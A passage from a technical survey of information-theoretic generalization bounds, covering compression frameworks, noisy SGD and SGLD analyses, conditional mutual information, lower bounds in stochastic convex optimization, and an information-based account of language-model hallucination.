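Without compression, this is the mutual information bound with its original constant. For the Gaussian sample mean under the absolute loss, where σ² = v, the uncompressed bound is infinite, but compression makes it finite. If Ŵ is the sample mean plus Gaussian noise, neither risk changes by more than the average size of the noise. At n = 100, the best noise level gives a bound of about 0.20√v, which is 26 times the true gap and twice the per-example bound.

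Sefidgaran and Zaidi also use the sample mean as an example, but they assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the squared distance between two models. On the whole space, only a loss that does not depend on the model satisfies this assumption. If the path between two models is divided into k equal steps, each step changes the loss by at most a constant over k², so the total change is at most a constant over k, which goes to zero as k grows. The Lipschitz condition used above avoids this problem.

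Compression also connects information with dimension. If the outputs lie on or near a d-dimensional set, describing them ten times more precisely takes about d·log 10 more nats. That is 2.3 million nats for a network with a million weights, but 23 if training reaches only a 10-dimensional set of weights. Sefidgaran and Zaidi apply this idea to the whole path that the weights take during training. Their bound on the average generalization gap along the path uses the number of nats needed to describe the path at a given precision. The rate-distortion dimension measures how fast this number grows as the precision becomes finer. It connects their framework to earlier work in which the fractal dimension of training paths controls generalization.

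### Coverage and cost

The four frameworks start from closely related inequalities. Each inequality bounds the average of a function by combining a term for dependence with a term for the size of the loss. The frameworks differ in how much of the remaining derivation their theorems cover.

Variable-size compressibility covers the widest range of bounds. The paper concentrates on PAC-Bayesian, rate-distortion and dimension-based bounds, but its theorem on averages also gives the CMI bound if the selection bits replace the training set and the pool stays fixed. The theorem also contains the basic Wasserstein bound as a trivial case. If the compressed output is independent of the data, the information term vanishes and only ε remains, which Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality then bounds without using the theorem. The framework does not cover general f-divergences, because the paper's alternatives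 to relative entropy are Rényi divergences of order above 1.

No single framework usefully covers every family, because the more bounds a theorem contains, the more the analyst has to supply. The largest improvements in the two running examples came from choices that these frameworks leave open, such as subtracting the best model's loss to get a fast rate for the Gaussian mean. For a numerical guarantee, a direct proof for the chosen family is usually better than a general theorem. General theorems are more helpful for carrying an idea from one family to another, as Lu and colleagues do with the size of the pool.

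| Framework | Starting inequality | Families recovered | Constants lost | Families left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugosi and Neu | Convex duality for a strongly convex measure | Mutual information, chi-squared, p-norms, smoothed entropy with Wasserstein distance | Factor √2 for mutual information in the one-bit example, 2 for chi-squared | CMI, chaining, high-probability bounds, fast rates |
| Chu and Raginsky | Decorrelation lemma | Mutual information, CMI, PAC-Bayesian, single-draw, stochastic chaining | Factor of at least 3.5, plus a term of order 1/√n | General f-divergences, Wasserstein bounds without information terms, dimension-based bounds |
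| Lu and colleagues | Donsker–Varadhan inequality within a block | Mutual information, per-example, pairwise and leave-one-out CMI | None | Chaining, Wasserstein bounds, general f-divergences, high-probability bounds |
| Sefidgaran and Zaidi | Change of measure with a compressed output | Mutual information, per-example, PAC-Bayesian, single-draw, rate-distortion, dimension-based | None for mutual information | General f-divergences; CMI and Wasserstein bounds need extra steps |

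## Bounds for noisy training and neural networks

Practitioners usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Once the starting weights and the order of the batches are fixed, the final weights are a deterministic function of the data, so I(S;W) can be infinite.

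Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method from Bayesian inference, adds Gaussian noise to each step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t g_t + ξ_t.

Here g_t is the average gradient on the batch, η_t is the step size, and the noise ξ_t has variance σ_t² in each of the d weights. Many papers set σ_t² = 2η_t/β, where the constant β is an inverse temperature, as in the Gibbs algorithm. If every batch is the whole training set, the method is called Langevin dynamics.

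### Adding up the information in each step

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace this line of work to *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018). Pensia, Jog and Loh replace the final weights with the whole path W₁, …, W_T, which can only increase the information about the training data. The chain rule then splits this information into one term per step. Given the previous weights, step t depends on the data only through its batch, so its term is at most the information that W_t carries about that batch.

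To bound this term, compare the entropy of the step with and without knowledge of the batch. If the batch is known, only the noise is uncertain, and its entropy is (d/2) log(2πeσ_t²). If the batch is unknown and no gradient is longer than L, the mean squared length of the step is at most dσ_t² + η_t²L². A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given mean squared length, so the step's entropy is at most (d/2) log(2πe(σ_t² + η_t²L²/d)). Subtracting and adding up the steps gives

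I(S;W) ≤ Σ_t (d/2) log(1 + η_t²L²/(dσ_t²)) ≤ Σ_t η_t²L²/(2σ_t²).

For a loss in [0,1], the mutual information bound then limits the gap to ½√(Σ_t η_t²L²/(nσ_t²)).

Suppose n = 50,000 and each batch has 100 examples, so an epoch (one pass through the data) takes 500 steps. With a step size of 0.01, gradients of length at most 10 and noise of standard deviation 0.01 per weight, each step adds at most 50 nats of information. The bound is 0.5 after one epoch and reaches 1, making it vacuous, after four. The noise is already very large. In a network with a million weights, it moves the weights a distance of about 10 per step, while the gradient moves them at most 0.1. Reducing the noise tenfold makes the bound vacuous after about 20 steps.

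Pensia and colleagues use a schedule with shrinking steps, η_t = c/t and σ_t² = η_t, so the bound grows only like √(log T). With one example per step, c = 0.1 and the same n and L, the bound is 0.024 after one epoch and 0.029 after a hundred. But the noise is again much larger than the gradient updates. In a model with a million weights, it moves the weight vector about 1,070 units from its starting point over the first epoch, while the gradients can move it at most 11.

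Because the proof covers the whole path, the bound also applies to any function of it, such as an average of the last few iterates. For a version of training with momentum, in which each step also continues part of the previous one, the bound is √2 times as large. Each batch may depend on earlier batches but not on the current weights.

The per-example bound of Bu and colleagues removes a factor of about √(log n) when the step size shrinks during training. In one epoch, each example directly affects only one step, so most examples are used when the steps are small. In the calculation above, this lowers the bound after one epoch from 0.024 to 0.014.

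### Forecasting each step from the other examples

The length L is a worst case over all weights and examples, and it can be very large for deep networks. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* replaces it with a quantity that can be measured in experiments. The proof leaves out one random example J and forecasts each training step from the other n − 1. If the batch doesn't contain J, the forecast is exact and the step adds nothing to the bound. If it does, the forecast uses the other examples' average gradient in place of J's.

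The actual step and the forecast are Gaussians with the same variance. If their means are a distance δ apart, their relative entropy is δ²/(2σ_t²), where

δ = (η_t/b) · ‖gradient of J − average gradient of the others‖

and b is the batch size. (The paper prints half the correct relative entropy, so its bounds for SGLD should be larger by a factor of √2.) For a loss in [0,1], the gap is at most the average of √(D/2), where D is the sum of these relative entropies along the path.

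In the earlier example with fixed steps, suppose the gradient of J differs from the average by a length of 10. Each batch that contains J then adds 0.005 nats. Four epochs add 0.02 nats, and the bound is 0.10 instead of 1. If every step used the full training set, the bound would be 0.0045.

In the paper's 2019 experiments, the squared differences were also 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient lengths. A gradient that all examples share moves the weights without revealing anything about any one example.

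### Identifying the training example from the path

These terms keep adding up for as long as training continues, even if the path has already revealed everything about J. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) gives a CMI version that avoids counting the same information twice. Its forecast uses the other n − 1 training examples and both members of one pair, and is missing only that pair's selection bit.

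At first the forecast uses the average of the two candidates' gradients. Each noisy step then provides evidence about which candidate the algorithm is using, and a likelihood-ratio test turns the evidence so far into a weight θ on the first candidate. For full-batch training, the next step costs

βη_t ‖difference between the two gradients‖² · (error of θ)² / (4n²) nats,

where the error is the distance of θ from 1 or 0, whichever is correct. A large difference between the gradients makes the current step more expensive but later steps cheaper, because it makes the candidates easier to tell apart. Once the test has identified the right one, the bound stops growing.

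Haghifam and colleagues measured the bounds on small image classifiers trained with Langevin dynamics. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The figures, now dated, are percentages for the 0-1 loss at the end of training.

| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
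|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Measured gap | 0.88 | 0.55 | 3.7 | 32.9 |
| Bound from gradient lengths | 600 | 245 | 599 | 20,754 |
| Bound from gradient differences | 68 | 21 | 83 | 4,113 |
| CMI bound | 45 | 17 | 48 | 72 |
| CMI bound with the best test | 39 | 13 | 41 | 63 |

The last bound is non-vacuous in every case, but it is 44 times the gap for the first network and 24 times for the second. It comes within a factor of two of the gap only on CIFAR-10, where the network overfits badly. On that dataset, the test made almost no errors after about 600 steps, and the bound levelled off. On the convolutional MNIST network, the test did only slightly better than guessing, so the CMI bound was only slightly tighter than the bound from gradient differences.

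### Bounds that stop growing with time

The sum over steps grows because the proof counts information in the whole path of weights, including information that later noise has erased. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, consider only the current weights. They track the relative entropy D_t between the distributions of W_t under training on two independent data sets, S and S′. The average of D_t over data sets is at least I(S;W_t).

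Two effects change D_t at each step. Different gradients push the two distributions apart, while the noise and a pull towards the origin bring them together. The result has the form

D_t ≤ a·D_{t−1} + c, with a < 1,

so D_t never exceeds c/(1 − a). If each step adds 0.05 nats and keeps 99.9 per cent of what was there, the total stays below 50 nats for ever. At n = 50,000 and a loss in [0,1], this limits the gap to 0.022. Without the forgetting, 100,000 steps would add up to 5,000 nats and a bound of 0.22.

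The theorem assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights and that the loss is dissipative, meaning that far from the origin, gradient descent always pulls the weights back toward it. An earlier time-independent bound by Farghly and Rebeschini made the same assumptions but grew without limit as the step size went to zero. The newer bound does not, but it contains a constant unrelated to the data, so it stays positive even if the two data sets always give identical gradients. Futami and Fujisawa can remove this constant for strongly convex losses and for bounded losses with a quadratic penalty on the weights.

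When a quadratic penalty is added to a loss bounded by C, the proven rate of forgetting is e^{8βC} times slower than for the penalty alone. With C = 1 and β = 10, that factor is about 5 × 10³⁴, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* describes β of order √n or more as typical. So although the ceiling exists, the theorem does not show that training of realistic length comes close to it for non-convex losses. That 2019 paper avoids arguments of this kind for a similar reason, conjecturing that SGLD in practice stops long before its distribution converges.

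### Noise that exists only in the proof

Real noise hurts training, and most networks are trained without it. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the noise can be confined to the analysis. Alongside the actual SGD path W_t, the proof constructs a virtual path that takes the same steps and adds Gaussian noise:

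W̃_{t+1} = W̃_t − η_t g_t + ξ_t.

The gradient g_t comes from the actual weights, so W̃_T is W_T plus the accumulated noise. The generalization gap of W_T equals the gap of W̃_T plus a correction for how much the noise changes the two risks. Summing the information from each step bounds the gap of W̃_T, and the correction is small if the loss surface around the final weights is flat.

The resulting bound has a trajectory term, which falls as the virtual noise increases, and a flatness term, which rises. Since the noise does not affect the algorithm, the analyst can choose the noise level afterwards to minimize the bound, provided that the level does not depend on the individual run.

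The Gaussian mean example shows why the condition on the loss still matters. Under squared loss, virtual noise raises both risks equally, so the correction is zero at every noise level, and the information goes to zero as the noise grows. No single σ satisfies the condition for every output. If one did, the bound would also go to zero, below the true gap of 2v/n.

For smooth losses and one pass through the data, Neu and colleagues bound the gap at order n^{−1/3} with small batches, but only if the step size is of order 1/n. With the more usual step size of 1/√n, their bound doesn't vanish. Batches of about √n examples allow the larger step size and give a rate of 1/√n. They acknowledge that the advantage their bound gives to large batches conflicts with experience, and that their analysis does not explain why SGD finds solutions that generalize well.

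Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, tightened the trajectory term. The bound of Neu and colleagues also charges for how much the gradient changes when noise perturbs the weights, and this charge increases throughout training. Wang and Mao removed it. With the best noise level, a constant learning rate η and a loss that is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, their bound is

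gap ≤ (3/2) · (σ²η²T · Σ_t V_t · H / n)^{1/3}.

V_t is the gradient dispersion, the mean squared distance between the batch gradient and its overall average. H is the trace of the Hessian at the final weights, which sums the curvature of the loss in every direction. The formula assumes that noise in the weights does not lower the population risk. With σ = 1/2, η = 0.01, V_t = 1, H = 100 and n = 50,000, the formula gives 0.35 after 500 steps and 0.88 after 2,000.

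Wang and Mao compared the bound with the measured gap for a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10. On a logarithmic scale, the bound followed the gap as they changed the network's width or replaced some labels with random ones. The dispersion fell early in training, rose when the network began to memorize noisy labels, and then fell again. Shortening the gradients whenever they started to grow kept test accuracy on MNIST at about 80 per cent with a fifth of all labels randomized. Even a perfect classifier would reach only about 82 per cent, because the test labels were randomized too.

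### Batch size and flatness

Wang and Mao's bound does not track the generalization gap when the batch size changes. In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. As the batches became smaller, the measured gap shrank while the bound rose.

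The formula makes this almost inevitable. For a fixed number of epochs and a fixed learning rate, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps T and roughly doubles the dispersion V_t. The product T · Σ_t V_t therefore grows about eightfold, and its cube root about doubles. The bound could fall only if the curvature H dropped by more than a factor of about eight. In the experiments, the flatness term partly followed the generalization gap, but the trajectory term moved in the opposite direction.

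Peng and colleagues respond by adding a second adjustment to the virtual path. Before adding noise, they shift the weights by an amount that may depend on everything in the run, including the training data and the final weights. The ideal shift moves the weights along flat directions, where the loss hardly changes, and brings the weights from different runs closer together, which reduces the information. According to the new bound, a network generalizes well if its final weights vary between runs mainly along such directions.

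With six trained networks per setting and a capped cross-entropy loss, the new bound followed the gap as the batch size and learning rate changed. Peng and colleagues report that it exceeded the gap by only a few percentage points. However, little of this accuracy comes from information theory. A constant λ controls how far the weights are shifted, and the batch-size experiments used λ = 10⁹. At that value, the shift replaces the change in the weights during each run with the average change over all runs. The shifted weights are then independent of the training set, so their gap is zero, and the "penalty" for the shift equals the original gap exactly. The bound therefore reduces to a second-order approximation of the gap, which Peng and colleagues estimate from validation data. They note that the information terms nearly vanish and name the reliance on population gradients as the paper's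 main limitation.

In the bounds above, the analyst must fix the virtual noise without using information from the training run. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, lets the noise covariance at each step depend on earlier weights, batches and gradients, as the step sizes of adaptive optimizers such as Adam do. Given this history, the noise is still Gaussian, so the argument for a single step still works.

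The comparison distribution cannot depend on the training set, so it cannot always use the same covariance. When the covariances differ, the bound includes the relative entropy between the two Gaussians, which can be large in high dimensions. If every variance is 10 per cent larger than in the comparison distribution, this term is 0.0023 nats per weight, or about 2,300 nats per step for a million weights. At n = 50,000 and a loss in [0,1], that alone makes the bound vacuous after 43 steps. The term disappears if the covariance follows a deterministic schedule, comes from public data, or can be computed from the earlier part of the virtual path.

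### Measuring prediction- and loss-based bounds

Bounds based on predictions or losses need no noise, real or virtual, because their information term is finite for every algorithm. Estimating them, however, requires repeated training. An experimenter draws a supersample, trains a network on the selected half and records its predictions or losses on the whole supersample. The experimenter repeats this with new selection bits to estimate how strongly the losses on each pair depend on that pair's bit, then averages over several supersamples. Ten supersamples with 30 runs each require training 300 networks.

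Like the earlier bounds, these require looking at only one pair at a time. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that this remains true when the square root is taken before averaging over pools. Wang and Mao add that the loss difference is the easiest quantity to estimate because it is a single number.

Even so, 30 runs per pool are few enough to bias the estimates upward. Suppose that a network misclassifies some example in half of its runs because of its random starting weights, whether or not the example was in training. The true information between the errors and the selection bits is then zero, but in 30 runs the two will match slightly by chance, and the usual estimate of √(2I) averages about 0.15. Reducing that average to 0.01 takes roughly 6,400 runs. Examples that the network always gets right cause no such error, so the estimates work best for accurate classifiers on easy tasks, such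 as telling handwritten 4s from 9s. On that task, the loss-difference bound was about twice the measured gap.

Merging all pairs into one estimate would reduce the number of runs needed, since each run would then supply n observations. But for single 0-1 losses, the merged estimate depends only on the two measured error rates, which brings back the circularity described earlier.

These evaluations use held-out examples, so they cannot be computed from a training set alone, and they describe the average over many networks, not the one in use. The CMI bound for Langevin dynamics needs only one extra example per simulated run, but it is also an average over data sets. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead use the relative entropy to a chosen prior, which can be computed from the training data. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous numerical bound for a deep network.

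Measured bounds are more useful for testing explanations. The batch-size experiment, for example, shows that gradient dispersion cannot explain why small batches generalize better.

### Language models and memorized facts

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, use the selection bits to study hallucination, where a language model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. They consider N plausible claims, of which a random n are true. The training set contains all the true claims, so the bit that records whether a claim was in training also records whether it is true. The model scores each claim and accepts those above a threshold.

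In a generalization bound, low information about the selection is good, because it means that the model treats training examples and new ones alike. Here the model must treat them differently, and low information is harmful. Suppose that the scores carry at most R nats per true claim about which claims are true, and that the model accepts a fraction α of the true ones. If true claims are very rare among the candidates, the fraction of false claims that it also accepts is at least

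exp(−(R + h(α))/α),

where h is again the entropy of a coin. With R = 2, a model that accepts every true claim must also accept at least 13.5 per cent of the false ones. Lowering its recall to 90 per cent reduces this minimum to 7.6 per cent. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but only more information about the facts can reduce both.

For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If a model always accepts the true date and accepts on average no more than one false date per person, the formula requires 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) per fact, which is about the amount needed to store a date.

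Real knowledge also contains patterns that a model can learn once and reuse. Xu and colleagues therefore split the information in a model into general rules, isolated facts, and leftover memory of which examples were in the training data. If the total is limited, more information about the rules or the training examples leaves less room for isolated facts. A model can thus learn the rules accurately and have a small generalization gap, yet still hallucinate about isolated facts. In their controlled experiments, adding rule-based data did not always improve how well the model recognized isolated facts, and the tradeoff was weaker in larger models.

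## Problems on which the bounds fail, and repairs

In stochastic convex optimization, the standard information-theoretic bounds can stay constant while the true generalization gap goes to zero. Theorists know the best possible rate in this simpler setting and algorithms that achieve it, so a loose bound is easier to interpret here than on a neural network, where nobody knows how tight a bound could be.

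### Stochastic convex optimization

A model is a vector w in a convex set, here usually the ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The loss ℓ(w,z) is convex and 1-Lipschitz in w. A learner's excess risk is its population risk minus that of the best model in the set. With n examples, the lowest excess risk a learner can guarantee for all such problems is of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension. Gradient descent achieves this rate with about n² steps of size n^(−3/2), and the proof uses algorithmic stability.

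Class-based bounds cannot explain this rate, because some models that minimize the training risk overfit badly unless n is of order d. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, therefore adapted the information bounds to this setting:

gap ≤ √(2 I(S;W)/n)  and  gap ≤ √(8·CMI/n).

For some learners, these are tight up to a constant factor. For gradient descent, they can be useless.

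### Gradient descent on sparse vectors

In one counterexample, each example z is drawn uniformly from d = 2n² coordinate vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The loss is minus the inner product of w and z. Gradient descent starts from zero and ends at about √n times the sample mean. At n = 100, the output w is 0.1 in the 100 or so coordinates that occur in the training set and 0 in the other 19,900. The loss is −0.1 on a training example and almost always 0 on a fresh one, so the gap is about 0.10, or 1/√n.

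The loss on an example therefore shows almost perfectly whether the algorithm trained on it. Each selection bit contributes nearly log 2 nats, so the CMI bound is about 2.35 for every n. Conditioning on a single pair or replacing the model with its losses doesn't improve the bound, because the bit can still be recovered in both cases.

Adding noise to the final weights is the usual remedy for a deterministic algorithm. Haghifam and colleagues rule out Gaussian noise as a remedy with a second problem, in which z is a string of random zeros and ones and d grows like n²2ⁿ. Some coordinates are zero in every training example. The loss makes gradient descent move the weight in each of these coordinates by one step and keep the other weights much closer to zero. Anyone who knows the pool can then use the weights to identify the training set, because a training example has zeros in all the coordinates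 whose weights moved by one step, and a fresh example almost never does.

With 20 training examples, the formulas of Haghifam and colleagues give 629 million coordinates, of which about 600 are marked. The marked coordinates move by 0.005. Noise that raises the population risk by only 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.0000056 per coordinate, nearly 900 times smaller than this movement and too small to hide the marks. Noise large enough to hide them changes the loss too much. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the information bound plus the correction for noise stays above a constant at every noise level, even if the analyst chooses the level with full knowledge of the distribution. They take absolute values in the correction because without them infinite noise would make the "bound" equal to the original gap, as in the batch-size experiment of Peng and colleagues.

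### Every accurate learner leaves a trace

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) shows that mutual information can be large for every accurate learner, so switching to another learner of the same accuracy does not help. In its example, the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖², and every coordinate of z is 1/√d or −1/√d. For any learner with excess risk of order 1/√n, some distribution makes I(S;W) at least of order d/n^(7/2), up to logarithmic factors. The sum of the per-example terms I(W;Zᵢ) is also at least this large. At fixed n, the resulting bounds grow like √d.

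The gap itself is small for every learner in this problem. Only the term −2⟨w,z⟩ of the loss contributes to it, so the gap is at most twice the average distance between the sample mean and the mean of the data distribution. This bounds the gap by 2/√n in any dimension, without any information theory.

Livni's result is consistent with the small bounds for SGLD and the Gibbs algorithm in earlier sections. Those algorithms can keep the information low with a fixed noise level or temperature, but then they lose accuracy as d grows.

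The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma, a tool from research on privacy attacks. Its main idea needs only one coordinate. Suppose the data are +1 or −1 with unknown mean p, and a learner estimates p by f(S). Let g(p) be the average estimate when the mean is p. Differentiating the probabilities of the data with respect to p gives

(1 − p²) g′(p) = E[f(S) Σᵢ (Zᵢ − p)].

An accurate learner's average estimate must rise roughly as fast as p, so g′ is close to 1 over most of the range. The right-hand side is then positive, so the estimate correlates with the training examples. In d dimensions with entries ±1/√d, summing over the coordinates gives a total correlation Σᵢ E⟨W, Zᵢ − μ⟩ of about 1, or 1/n per example.

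High dimension makes this small correlation visible. Take n = 100, d = 10,000 and μ = 0, and let the learner output the sample mean. Its inner product with a training example averages 0.01, and its inner product with a fresh example averages 0. The standard deviation is 0.001 in both cases, so a threshold at 0.005 separates the two groups almost perfectly. With the loss ½‖w − z‖², the generalization gap equals the average difference of 0.01. The information is large because this difference is easy to detect, although it has little effect on the loss.

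### From bits to examples

Livni's bound leaves open whether the learner reveals a little about many examples or a lot about a few, since a single example can contain d bits. CMI distinguishes these cases because each example contributes at most one bit to it. Livni asked whether some learner could have a CMI well below √n and still achieve an excess risk of order 1/√n.

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that for every learner with excess risk at most ε, some distribution makes CMI at least of order 1/ε² for a linear loss on the unit ball, and at least of order 1/ε for a strongly convex loss. These orders match the smallest sample sizes needed to reach this accuracy. A learner that uses its data efficiently therefore has a CMI of order n, so its CMI bound does not go to zero. The same lower bounds hold when the analyst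 conditions only on the pair that each bit selects from.

For the squared loss, the count follows from the correlations Tᵢ = ⟨W − μ, Zᵢ − μ⟩, which add up to about 1. In high dimension the centred training examples are nearly orthogonal, so ΣTᵢ² is at most about ‖W − μ‖², which the accuracy requirement limits to 2ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least (ΣTᵢ)²/ΣTᵢ², or about 1/(2ε), examples must contribute to the sum. Fresh examples have almost no correlation with W, so the contributing examples can be distinguished from them.

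A learner with more data than it needs can ignore the extra examples, which shows that the lower bounds have the right order. But ignoring data doesn't repair the CMI bound. With 10,000 examples, training on only 100 of them limits the generalization gap to 0.24 but raises the excess risk from order 0.01 to order 0.1.

Attias and colleagues also use the correlations to build an attack. An adversary who knows the data distribution sees the trained model and one example at a time, and guesses whether the example was in the training set. For every efficient accurate learner, there is some distribution on which the adversary can identify a constant fraction of the training set while almost never mistaking a fresh example for a training example. The lower bound on CMI also rules out small compression schemes, so an efficient learner for these problems, unlike a support vector machine in low dimension,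 cannot rebuild its output from a few training examples.

Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization* that an attack like this becomes unavoidable at nearly the same accuracy at which differential privacy becomes impossible. In Euclidean geometry, the best learners at a fixed privacy level have an excess risk of order 1/√n + √d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Some learners with excess risk at or above that level leave no example identifiable. For some problems, every learner whose excess risk α is lower than that level by a factor of log²n leaves order 1/α² examples identifiable, as many as it needs for learning.

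For classification, by contrast, Voitovych and colleagues show that an accurate learner can prevent an adversary from identifying more than order D log²n of its n training examples, where D is the VC dimension of the class. This holds even for classes, such as thresholds, that no private algorithm can learn.

### Information in the losses

A lower bound on the information in a model does not carry over to its losses, because the losses can contain less information. Yueksel proves a lower bound for loss differences, which applies to linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, with or without a regularizer. The data again have entries ±1/√d, and d must be at least a constant times n. If a learner stays in the unit ball and is accurate for every distribution in the family, then at the optimal sample size its loss differences contain order n bits of information about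 the selection bits for some distribution. The main results have a computer-checked proof.

Ridge regularization provides the simplest case. The loss is ½‖w‖² − ⟨w,z⟩, and the minimizer of the training risk is again the sample mean. Write Dᵢ for the second candidate of pair i minus the first. The loss difference is −⟨W, Dᵢ⟩, and it splits into

- a signal, (−1)^{Uᵢ}‖Dᵢ‖²/(2n), which is close to +1/n or −1/n depending on the selection bit
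- noise of order 1/√(nd) from the other pairs and from the mean of the pool, when μ is close to zero.

When d is well above n, the noise is smaller than the signal, so the sign of the loss difference usually reveals the bit. In Yueksel's simulations with d = 64n, each pair carried about 0.9 bits for every n between 50 and 3,000. The gap is close to 1/n, but the bound that uses the range of the loss differences stayed at about 2.1, which was 6,290 times the gap at n = 3,000.

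The range is 2, while a typical loss difference is about 1.13/n. The second-moment bound from the section on losses replaces the range with this typical size. If every pair carries I nats, the bound is √(2I) times the typical size. For I = 0.62 nats (0.9 bits), the bound is about 1.26/n, which has the right order.

However, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |gap| ≤ √E[Δᵢ²], or 1.13/n, without an information term. The information term improves on this only if a pair carries less than half a nat of information, and here it carries more. All the improvement over the constant bound therefore comes from the loss differences, which are small in these problems because the learner is accurate.

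Adding noise gives a similar result. If an observer sees each loss difference with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, the largest total information over the family is of order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits, where ε is the excess risk, so a constant fraction of a bit per pair remains when τ = ε. Raising τ to the range removes nearly all the information and makes the bound at most 1.44 times the average gap for ridge regularization, but Cauchy–Schwarz again gives a bound of the same order without using information.

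The amount of information in a model does not determine how much remains after this noise is added. Yueksel compares two learners whose outputs are one-to-one functions of each other, so their models always carry the same information. With noise of size n^(−2/3) and n = 1,000,000, the first learner's loss differences carry at most 300 bits for every distribution in the family, while the second learner's carry at least 125,000 bits for one of the distributions.

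### What the repairs rely on

*Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces the range of the loss with a measure of stability, which compares models trained on datasets that differ in one example. If replacing one example changes the loss at any point by at most β, the change-of-measure argument for a selection bit gives a bound of the form β√(2I), where I is at most log 2. For gradient descent on the sparse vectors, β is about 1/√n, so the bound regains the right order. But uniform stability alone already limits the gap to β, while the bound with the information term is about 1.18β in the worst case. The information term can still help for distributions where I is small.

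Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, measure the information of a compressed model instead of the original. They multiply the weights by a random matrix that maps them to a space of much lower dimension, add noise there and map the result back. As in the compression framework of Sefidgaran and Zaidi, the bound is the sum of an information term for the compressed model and a distortion term, which is the difference between the generalization gaps of the original and compressed models. For linear losses on the unit ball, projecting to one dimension gives a bound of 8/√n for every learner, distribution and original dimension.

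The compression removes most of the information, so the distortion term must account for most of what the original model learned from its sample. The proof controls this term with random projections, which preserve inner products on average, and with the concentration of the data around their mean. For linear losses, concentration alone is enough. The gap is E⟨W, Z̄ − μ⟩, where Z̄ is the sample mean, and it is at most 1/√n for data of length at most 1. The new bound therefore has the right order but is eight times the direct one. For a wider family of losses that depend on w and z through their inner product, the projection needs about √n dimensions and the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

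The table applies these approaches to gradient descent on the sparse vectors with n = 100, where the gap is 0.10. The last column uses the same property of the problem without any information term.

| Property used | Bound with information | Bound without information |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the loss | 2.35 | 2 |
| Typical size of the loss differences | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Stability | 0.12 | 0.10 |
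| Projection, quantization and concentration | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Dong and colleagues proposed binarizing the losses, which gives exactly 0.10 here. Rescaled to [0,1], the loss is 0.45 on a training example and 0.50 on most fresh ones. The exact loss value reveals the bit, but once the loss is randomly rounded to 0 or 1, it carries only about 0.00125 nats of information about the bit. The rounding acts like noise as large as the loss's range, but the resulting equality only restates the gap, as explained earlier.

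### Does accurate learning require memorization?

Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that good generalization does not require memorization, which appears to conflict with the attacks of Attias and colleagues. For the same linear problem, they show how to compress any learner's output so that its average gap changes by at most order n^(−r), for any chosen r > 0. No adversary given the compressed output can identify a constant fraction of the training set without also flagging many fresh examples as training data.

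The two results concern different goals, since the lower bounds apply only to learners with low population risk, not just a small gap. A learner that always outputs the zero vector is useless, but it has no gap and memorizes nothing. It satisfies the first guarantee at r = 1/2 because no gap in this problem exceeds 1/√n.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also give a stronger version, in which the compressed model's population risk stays close to the original's, but the compressed model leaves the unit ball. Its mean squared length grows roughly like the original dimension divided by the compressed one. With n = 100, r = 1/2 and a dimension of n⁴ log n, which the published version of the lower bound assumes, the squared length is about 400,000 instead of at most 1. A linear loss does not penalize this extra length. The random parts of the long vector average out in the population risk, but they hide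 the small correlations that the adversary looks for.

Attias and colleagues cover learners that leave the ball, but with a loss changed to rise with distance from the ball. The compressed model has a length of about 630, so its loss exceeds 600 and it is no longer accurate. Projecting it back onto the ball would divide its correlation with μ by about 630, which would also make it inaccurate. The results are therefore compatible.

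| Result | Requirement on accuracy | Allowed outputs | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attias and colleagues: CMI of order 1/ε² | Excess risk at most ε with high probability, for every distribution | Unit ball, or anywhere if the loss penalizes leaving it | At least order n² log n |
| Voitovych and colleagues: order n identifiable examples | Expected excess risk near the optimum, for every distribution | A bounded set | At least order n, up to logarithms |
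| Yueksel: order n bits in loss differences | Expected excess risk at most ε, for every distribution in the family | Unit ball | At least order n |
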